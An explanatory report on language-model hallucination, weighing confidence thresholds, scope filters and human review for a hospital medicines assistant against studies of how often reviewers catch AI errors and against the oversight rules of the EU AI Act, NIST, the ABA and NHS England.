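On AA-Omniscience, the models with the most correct answers often decline very few questions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5's score was much higher than its predecessor's, mostly because it got more answers right and only slightly because it declined more often.

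This rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so 86% doesn't mean GPT-5.5 was usually wrong. The table converts the published scores into shares of all questions. The figures for the other two models come from Artificial Analysis' later version, 1.1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier edition) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
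| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the later edition. It gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (right minus wrong), 54, because it declined many questions that Claude Fable 5.1 got wrong.

A model can also decline to answer too often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, the third of which was 46. Together, these figures mean that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A hospital that chose a model by hallucination rate alone might get one that often gives no answer.

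Models have improved since the test began. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Grok 4 was the most accurate at the time, while Anthropic's models led on net score because they hallucinated less. The later top score of 54 is on a harder set of questions. Models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the ones Artificial Analysis keeps secret, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results.

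The questions are difficult and come from many fields, and the models answer them without documents to consult. The figures help compare how readily models guess, but a hospital would need its own test to find out how often an assistant is wrong about the hospital's medicines.

### Choosing how much to answer

A company can also control when a model answers by giving each answer a confidence score and withholding any below a threshold, a method called selective answering. Two measures of how well it works are coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

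Suppose the hospital tests its medicines assistant on 1,000 questions. The table uses invented numbers to show the results at four thresholds. In the last two columns, each right answer earns one point, and each wrong answer loses one point in one column and nine in the other.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong, share of answered | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
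|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 748 | 252 | 25% | 496 | −1,520 |
| 50% | 800 | 698 | 102 | 13% | 596 | −220 |
| 80% | 600 | 568 | 32 | 5% | 536 | 280 |
| 95% | 400 | 392 | 8 | 2% | 384 | 320 |

If the hospital counts only right answers, it should set no threshold. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the best of the four thresholds is 50%. With a penalty of nine points, the best is 95%, even though the assistant then leaves 600 questions unanswered.

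The first errors can be removed without losing many right answers. Raising the threshold from nothing to 50% prevents 150 wrong answers and loses 50 right ones, while raising it from 80% to 95% prevents only 24 more wrong answers and loses another 176 right ones. The second increase is worth making only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for a drug with a narrow margin between a useful and a dangerous dose, but it may not be for a question about whether to take a tablet with food, so the hospital might set different thresholds for different kinds of question.

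A threshold works only as well as the confidence score it is applied to. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, raising the threshold makes the model answer fewer questions without lowering the share of its answers that are wrong. A score that is always too high can still work if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the hospital then has to choose the threshold from test results rather than take "95% sure" literally.

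A 2% error rate measured on medicines the hospital has stocked for years is also a poor guide to the error rate on one it adds next month. If the hospital changes a limit and that makes one of the model's answers wrong, the model will still give the answer with the same 98% confidence as before, so any threshold below 98% will let it through.

### Filters, thresholds and instructions

A scope filter decides whether to accept a question before the model answers it. The filter may be a list of permitted topics or a separate classifier trained on examples of questions to accept and reject. It can wrongly accept some questions and wrongly reject others.

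Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions to the hospital's assistant are out of scope. The filter blocks 90 of them, but it also blocks 5% of the 900 in-scope questions, which is 45. Ten out-of-scope questions still reach the model, and a third of the 135 blocked questions are blocked needlessly. That share would rise if out-of-scope questions became rarer.

The hospital could then rely on the model to decline some of the remaining ten questions. The ten models tested leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions. At that rate, the hospital's model would answer about three of the ten. The actual number would probably be higher, because a question that gets past the filter is likely to closely resemble a permitted one, which may also make it harder for the model to decline.

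A list of permitted medicines blocks questions about a new drug, which a classifier might accept because they sound medical. But it also blocks questions in which a nurse misspells a name or uses an unlisted brand name, and it doesn't stop the model from giving an outdated dose for a listed medicine. The hospital can reduce needless refusals by adding brand names and common misspellings to the list, though loose matching could confuse one drug with another.

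Confidence thresholds can catch some gaps that a filter can't detect, because they depend on how the model handles each question. The separate program in the ten-model test shows how much a better confidence signal can help, but it needs access to the model's internal values. A company using a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, but it can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and decline to answer if the results differ. Neither method works well for an outdated fact, which the model may repeat confidently every time.

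The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "If the answer is not in these pages, say that you don't know". This makes refusals more likely, but it doesn't give the model a new way to tell which questions it should refuse. Stricter wording may therefore increase needless refusals along with useful ones. Jung and Gonen found that models make things up more readily when a question presumes that something exists, so the hospital could have ordinary software check that a medicine is in the formulary before asking the model for its dose.

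| Method | Catches best | Often misses | Common cause of needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope filter | A change of subject | Gaps and outdated facts inside the field | Unusual wording, brand names, misspellings |
| Confidence threshold | Rare facts that the model is unsure of | Outdated facts that it learned well | Correct answers with low scores |
| Instruction to decline | Obvious gaps in the supplied pages | Questions with plausible but unsupported answers | Cautious wording |

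The methods work better together than alone, but their needless refusals also add up. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of permitted questions and a threshold then withholds answers to 10% of the rest, nurses get no answer to 14.5% of permitted questions. Some nurses will reword a question until it gets through. Others will ask a general chatbot on their phones, and any wrong dose it gives them won't appear in the hospital's error count.

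## Why must a person check narrow systems as well as general ones?

Filters and confidence thresholds stop some wrong answers, but others still reach the nurse. Regulators and professional bodies therefore usually want a person to check the output or supervise the system, however narrow it is. The usual reasons are that every system makes some errors, that errors can do serious harm, that a system can't reliably flag its own errors, and that someone has to answer for the result. These reasons all support some kind of oversight, but they don't always justify having a person read every output.

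### Some errors always remain

Legal tools that search a database still misdescribe cases, and speech recognisers still write sentences nobody said. The US standards agency NIST expects such errors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI, calls hallucination "confabulation" and describes it as a "natural result" of how these models work.

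NIST adds that the problem is particularly relevant to open-ended requests for long answers and to fields that demand expertise or knowledge of the context. A medical tool that fills in a short form avoids long answers, but its field still demands expertise.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many errors there are, how much harm they do and how much effort the check takes. A check isn't justified just because some errors remain. Reference books contain misprints, for example, yet no hospital has someone verify every line of every book.

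### How a 1% error rate can do more harm than a 10% rate

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. For a system that people use many times, this becomes:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × average harm per error

The error rate here is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The table uses invented figures and puts a price on harm so that different uses can be compared.

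| System and use | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm | Harm per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow medical tool, drug doses | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | £200 | £20,000 | £2.00 |
| General chatbot, casual questions | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | £1 | £1,000 | £0.10 |
| General chatbot, drug doses | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | £200 | £200,000 | £20.00 |

The medical tool makes a tenth as many errors as the chatbot does in casual use, but causes 20 times as much harm. A wrong dose does the same harm whether a small model or a large one produced it. Narrowing a system's scope is still worthwhile, because the chatbot would cause ten times as much harm as the medical tool if nurses asked it about doses.

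If the chatbot answered a million casual questions, the total expected harm would rise to £100,000, more than the medical tool's. But the expected harm per answer would still be only 10p, so checking an answer would save at most 10p on average.

Checking an output is worth the cost when:

error rate × harm per error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of checking one output

Suppose a check takes a pharmacist a minute, costs 50p and catches 60% of errors. It would prevent £1.20 of harm per answer from the medical tool, but only 6p per answer from the chatbot in casual use. At these figures, checking the medical tool is worthwhile until its error rate falls to about 0.4%.

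The average of £200 could come from 99 harmless errors and one that costs £20,000. Someone who looked at a handful of the tool's errors would probably conclude that they were all trivial. The formula also leaves out reviewers who change a right answer to a wrong one, and it doesn't show who bears the harm. The hospital pays for the check, but a wrong dose harms the patient, so a hospital that counts only its own costs will check too little. This is a reason to have rules about review instead of leaving the decision to each organisation.

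### What a person can add

If a nurse asks the assistant to justify a wrong dose, it may give a convincing reason. NIST warns that a model can invent reasoning or citations to support an answer, which makes people more likely to trust that answer. Confidence scores also miss some errors, such as outdated dose limits.

This is a reason to have an independent check, but a person doesn't always have to do it. Ordinary software can compare every dose with the current formulary and doesn't get tired. A second language model is less independent than it seems, because it may have learned from much of the same text. For example, the coding models that Churilov tested invented some of the same package names.

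A person checking the output helps most when they have information the software lacks. A doctor who has just seen a patient will know that nobody mentioned antibiotics, even if the note lists them, but a clerk who sees only the finished note can't tell whether anyone did.

### Who answers for a mistake

A patient who receives the wrong dose can't hold a language model responsible. NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the person who uses an AI scribe accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the patient's record.

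The organisation may be liable too. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a hospital may have a duty of care that it can't pass on to others, including the tool's supplier. It also describes liability for AI as largely unsettled, with few court cases to go by.

Accountability alone doesn't require someone to read every output. A hospital is responsible for its blood test results, but staff test the machines regularly and investigate odd results instead of repeating every test by hand. Accountability also doesn't make errors easier to find. If a doctor has ten seconds to approve each note, the signature mainly determines who is blamed for mistakes. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who warned that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

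### Checking everything, checking a sample and supervising

The hospital could have a pharmacist check every dose before a nurse uses it. This is the only form of human oversight that can protect each patient from a one-off error, and it costs the most. With the figures above, checking 10,000 answers would cost £5,000.

The hospital could instead have the pharmacist check a random sample. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong and the pharmacist checks 200, the sample will contain about two of the errors, and the other 98 will go unchecked. Sampling protects few individual patients, but it lets the hospital estimate the error rate and notice if it rises. If a sample of 300 answers contains no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

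The hospital could also put someone in charge of the system as a whole, with the power to override an answer or switch the assistant off. A supervisor might notice that the assistant has been giving an old paracetamol limit all morning and switch it off. Supervision works best for errors that repeat or cause visible trouble. The supervisor will probably miss a single wrong dose that looks normal.

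### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for tasks in eight areas, such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. They also include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system operates.

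In most cases, then, Article 14 requires people to supervise the system and be able to stop it, but not to check every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd from a camera image. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. A face-matching system does a single task, so Article 14 applies its strictest check to one of the narrowest kinds of system.

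The organisation that uses a high-risk system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and users. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but a reviewer who knows about the bias can still fall for it.

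None of this applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives deadlines of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from a system's intended purpose when classifying its use in one of the eight areas. The size of the model and the breadth of its training don't determine whether that use is high-risk. A supplier can't lower the classification just by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

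However, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in one of the eight areas is exempt if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The supplier has to document why the exemption applies, and a system that profiles people can never qualify.

Under the draft guidelines, suppliers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into narrow parts. Suppose one program copies qualifications from job applications into a table and another ranks the applicants. The copying program might be exempt by itself, but the two count as one high-risk system if they work together to influence who gets the job.

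### Standards and professional rules

NIST's voluntary guide suggests actions to organisations but doesn't require anyone to check outputs. Its definition of confabulation covers false statements, departures from the user's material and contradictions within the same conversation. It generally uses "generative AI" to mean models trained on broad data, so a small model that a bank built from scratch on its own documents may fall outside its main subject. This limit on the guide's coverage isn't evidence that such models are safe to leave unchecked.

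The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, allows the amount of checking to vary more with the tool. It advises US lawyers on how existing professional rules apply to generative AI, although each state sets its own binding rules. Lawyers must verify output, but how much depends on the tool and the task. Output from a tool designed for legal practice or for one particular legal task may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has good experience with the tool.

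Under the opinion, lawyers can also check only a sample in some cases. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on some of them and found the summaries accurate. The opinion also says that lawyers should check all the output they submit to a court, including the analysis and every citation.

NHS England's guidance on AI scribes is stricter, even though a scribe is a fairly narrow tool. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported on 2 April that NHS England tells staff to check the notes "every time" and soon enough for the review to be meaningful. Staff must correct any mistakes before the notes enter the record. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

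NHS England also wants hospitals to audit notes and monitor the tool's performance independently of the manufacturer. This could conflict with its guidance that a hospital may delete the recording once a professional has approved the note, because an auditor would then have nothing to compare the note with. But the guidance also allows hospitals to keep recordings longer to monitor accuracy, and a hospital that wants to measure invented text will need to keep at least a sample of them.

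A tool's scope can affect whether it counts as a medical device. NHS England considers a tool that only transcribes speech unlikely to be a medical device, because a qualified user can easily verify the text, but a tool that also summarises with generative AI probably is one. Staff still have to check the output of both. Whisper's transcripts have included words nobody said, which suggests that even a plain transcript can be hard to verify for anyone who can't remember or replay the conversation.

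| Rule | Status | Oversight it asks for | Does a narrow system need less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supervision with power to stop; two people confirm each remote biometric match | Only if exempt, for example as a low-risk procedural task |
| NIST's guide | Voluntary | No required form | No separate rule |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Depends on the task; everything submitted to a court | Sometimes |
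| NHS England on AI scribes | National guidance | Every note, plus audits | No |

### When review costs more than it saves

Suppose a council uses a small model to sort incoming letters into six departments. It missorts 0.5% of them, and each mistake costs £3 to correct, so mistakes cost an average of 1.5p per letter. If a clerk paid £30 an hour takes ten seconds to check each letter, the check costs about 8p. Checking every letter would therefore cost more than five times what it saved, even if the clerk caught every mistake.

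The AI Act's exemption is probably the strongest official support for this view, because it removes the oversight duty for some systems even in areas lawmakers consider sensitive. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that limiting the high-risk list avoids unnecessary burdens on most systems. The bar association's opinion also supports this view by accepting less checking for some tools. But neither measures what review costs or saves, so the case depends on each organisation's own figures.

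The exemption requires a limited task that poses no significant risk and a system that does not profile people. The bar association's example adds a test of the tool on the kind of documents it will handle. The expected-harm calculation suggests that mistakes should also do little harm and be reversible, that someone should be likely to notice them, and that the organisation should keep checking a sample of the output to detect any rise in the error rate.

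Measuring a very low error rate requires checking many answers. To be 95% confident that the medical tool's rate is below 0.4%, the hospital would need to check about 750 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If its checkers catch only 60% of errors, they would need to check about 1,250 answers and find none. Even then, the hospital would know little about how serious any remaining errors could be.

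An article in the National Law Review objects to the bar association's advice because companies constantly update their tools, so one that worked well for a lawyer last week may not work well today. The bar association's own opinion calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target". The objection is strong when people rely on past experience with a commercial chatbot, but weaker for a small model on the hospital's own computers, which stays the same until the hospital changes it. The hospital can test that version once and test again after each update. But medicines and dose limits change, so even an unchanged model can become less accurate.

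The hospital can also check some answers and not others. Suppose that 1,000 of the medical tool's 10,000 answers are about drugs with a narrow margin between a safe dose and a dangerous one, and that these answers account for £16,000 of the £20,000 of expected harm. Checking them costs £500 and prevents £9,600 of harm. Checking the other 9,000 costs £4,500 and prevents only £2,400. Checking all 10,000 still saves more than it costs, but the hospital would do better to check every answer about these drugs and a sample of the rest.

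## How often do human reviewers catch invented output?

The hospital's calculations for its medicines tool assumed that a pharmacist catches 60% of wrong doses, which may be optimistic. In two experiments, qualified reviewers checked language model output containing known errors and caught fewer than half of them. Most research of this kind has tested doctors, and some of the errors were slips or omissions rather than hallucinations, but a reviewer has to find those too.

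### Eighteen draft replies, four with errors

More than 100 health systems use language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 such drafts and edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

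PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the errors in four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so for each error at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

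All the doctors worked from the same drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made when writing the replies themselves. They might also have been more careful with real patients. In practice, 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). This low rate doesn't show that they caught the faulty drafts. The software also gave staff more to read by drafting replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

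Experts in education did somewhat better than the primary care doctors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in a language model's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors in which the model found something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it overlooked something.

### Doctors who take bad advice

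Doctors also use language models as advisers, and must then ignore bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers left the suggestions unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

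Doctors given unaltered suggestions chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors given some suggestions with planted errors. If both groups did equally well when the suggestions were sound, the second group got only about 62% of the cases with faulty suggestions right, even though many doctors didn't look at the suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

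No group in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping one group rather than bad ones misleading the other. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by having 46 dermatology doctors first answer each question alone. The doctors then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system built for the study, and could change their own answers.

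The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (65%). Overall, the system helped far more than it hurt, but the doctors were an unreliable check on its mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. These figures don't carry over directly to a language model, because the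 suggestions were ratings on a scale, not text, and the error rate was high.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%, among experts assessing tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. But the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher when the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

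### Why reviewers miss errors

A hallucinated sentence reads like the true sentences around it, so a reviewer can't find it by looking for bad writing. People may also trust fluent text more. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it covers didn't test it directly.

Checking a claim also takes time. To verify every line of a note from a 15-minute consultation, a doctor would have to replay the whole recording, which could take longer than writing the note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to software more when its output was harder to check. Fixing the errors doctors do find uses up some of the time the software saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) found that errors and needless details in drafted replies led to more editing.

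Some errors are obvious only to someone who took part in the consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a check of three commercial AI scribes, two of which wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

The evidence is mixed on time pressure, which people often blame for missed errors. In the tissue experiment, experts under time pressure took bad advice about as often as experts without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did.

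A reviewer may also sign a note without reading it. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes have mostly measured time saved and workload, not whether doctors catch the errors in the notes. A hospital that requires doctors to check every note may therefore not know how many errors the doctors remove.

### Invented citations in court

A lawyer can usually check whether a court case exists by searching a legal database for a minute or two, but people still file documents that cite invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United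 States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out inventions that a lawyer removed before filing, and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI either. The listed cases would be about 11% of the total if there were 20,000 such filings, but about 0.1% if there were 2 million. The list can't give a rate of hallucination or of failed review, and its growth could reflect wider use of AI or more suspicious judges as well as careless lawyers.

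The list does show that review fails even when the check is easy and skipping it can bring severe penalties. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training for lawyers. Some people on the list may have had no lawyer to check their work. For those who did, the lawyer more likely skipped the check than searched for the case and failed to notice that it wasn't there.

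### Do people check less carefully when errors are rare?

Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in a luggage X-ray, miss it more often when it rarely appears. They call this the prevalence effect. Someone who has looked at hundreds of harmless bags may stop searching each one sooner or want stronger evidence before raising the alarm.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the effect among people labelling data for AI systems. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one of the studies, when 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them.

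Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem of missed errors. Suppose three people each catch 40% of errors independently. If a hospital goes by majority vote, they catch only 35%, because two of them have to notice the same error. If a single objection is enough to hold back a document, they catch 78%. But if each person also objects to 5% of correct documents, the group will hold back 14% of correct documents.

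Reviewers could therefore be less alert when a narrow system makes fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument about AI output, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Biro and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their results, since 14 of their 18 drafts had no significant error.

For language-model text, though, this is an inference, because none of the experiments on doctors tested whether the same reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when a model makes fewer. The planted errors were common, affecting 22% of the drafted replies and half of the suggestions in the faulty arm of the Pakistan trial. If the prevalence effect applies to text, people who review a model with a 1% error rate will probably do worse than the doctors in these experiments. A direct test would give reviewers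 the same faulty documents mixed with different numbers of sound ones.

### Could less alert reviewers cancel the gain from narrowing?

Suppose a general model produces 10,000 documents, 10% of which contain an error, and reviewers catch 85% of the errors, leaving 150 uncaught. If a narrow system produces the same number of documents with an error rate of 1.5%, and its less alert reviewers catch only 70% of the errors, 45 remain. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how error rates and catch rates interact.

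The gain from narrowing disappears when the narrow system's reviewers catch only this share of errors:

break-even catch rate = 1 − (general error rate ÷ narrow error rate) × (1 − general catch rate)

If the narrow system's error rate is 1.5%, its break-even catch rate is zero, because it makes only 150 errors and is no worse than the general system even if its reviewers approve everything. When narrowing the scope reduces errors by less, a drop in the catch rate can more easily cancel the improvement.

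| Assumed error rate | Errors in 10,000 documents | Errors left if reviewers catch 85% | Errors left if reviewers catch 70% | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (general) | 1,000 | 150 | 300 | – |
| 8% | 800 | 120 | 240 | 81% |
| 5% | 500 | 75 | 150 | 70% |
| 1.5% | 150 | 22.5 | 45 | 0% |

If narrowing a model's scope only halves its error rate, a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 85% to 70% cancels the benefit. If narrowing only lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%, a fall of about four points is enough.

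But an 85% catch rate is optimistic. The doctors in the patient-message experiment caught about a third of the faulty drafts. If reviewers of the general model did no better, they would miss about 667 of its 1,000 errors. A narrow system that cut errors by more than a third would then leave fewer errors even without any review. Inattention can therefore cancel a large improvement only if reviewers would otherwise catch a large share of the errors.

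The total also depends on how much people use the system. If 45 errors remain in every 10,000 documents, a company that liked its narrow system enough to produce more than about 33,000 documents with it would again let through more than 150 errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half.

Reviewers of a narrow system could also catch fewer errors because the remaining ones are less obvious. For example, if a form or an approved list allows only plausible doses, any wrong dose will look plausible. Hron and colleagues' automatic detectors may have had a similar problem with larger models' errors.

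Reviewers of the narrow system also catch fewer errors for the same effort. They find an error in about one document in 95, compared with about one in 12 for the general model. At a minute per document, they would go more than an hour and a half between errors, on average.

### Can a reviewer make a flawed tool acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools without fixing them. A promise of human oversight makes a tool look safe enough to adopt, and when the tool fails, the agency can blame the reviewer. Green proposes that agencies justify each tool before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works.

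His objection applies most strongly to tools that make predictions. A judge who reads a forecast that a defendant will commit another crime cannot look up whether it is correct. Checking text against a source is easier, as when a pharmacist compares a dose with the formulary or a lawyer looks up a cited case. Better tools could help these reviewers catch more errors.

But a better catch rate addresses only part of Green's argument. Suppose a hospital would reject an assistant that gets 10% of doses wrong, but accepts it because a pharmacist will check each dose. If the pharmacist catches 60% of the errors, 4% of doses are still wrong. The pharmacist's signature may also make the hospital less inclined to demand a more accurate assistant.

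### Showing the source beside the claim

A link to the source makes output easier to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked paperwork for court judgments against people who hadn't responded to a claim. An assistant that gave citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their review time by 24% to 34%. The reported gains imply that their accuracy without it was roughly 88%, so the assistant removed a little under half of their mistakes. However, the comparison measures how much AI helps with a review, not how well people catch planted errors in the AI's own output.

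Citing sources can also make wrong answers more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the dermatology doctors whether any of CORA's citations supported its answer, and compared the doctors' judgments with what they did next.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
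| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citation looked supportive, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the source more favourably. Still, citations helped on balance, because when most of the doctors rating a question saw support for CORA's answer, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't.

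A model's written explanations are a poor substitute for sources. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

### Sending doubtful output to people

Software can also show reviewers where errors are likely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors, in which three of ChatGPT's six suggestions contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each suggestion, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

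The doctors received all the cues together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. A green light could also do harm if the three models had all learned the same outdated fact.

Routing could counter the prevalence effect by giving reviewers fewer documents, a larger share of which contain errors. Suppose a detector screens the narrow system's 10,000 documents, which contain 150 errors, and flags 80% of the faulty documents and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag about 610 documents, 120 of them faulty, or about one in five. If that rate made reviewers alert enough to catch 85% of the errors in the flagged documents, 48 errors would remain. Less alert reviewers who read all 10,000 documents would leave 45, so routing would do almost as well for about 6% of the work. But 30 of the 48 errors would be in documents no reviewer saw, so the company would still need to check a sample of the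 unflagged documents.

### Planting test errors

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it works. A hospital could test its oversight by planting 100 wrong doses in a pharmacist's queue over several months and blocking them from reaching the ward even if the pharmacist approved them. If the pharmacist caught 70, the true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 78%.

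The labelling experiment suggests that planted errors could also keep reviewers alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Reviewers might also reject more correct answers, though. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. A pharmacist who spots a dose of 30 grams may still approve 4 grams for a patient who should have 3.

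### Leaving the mechanical checks to software

Software can check whether a cited court case exists. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker called Pelaikan, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is harder, and is a better use of a lawyer's time.

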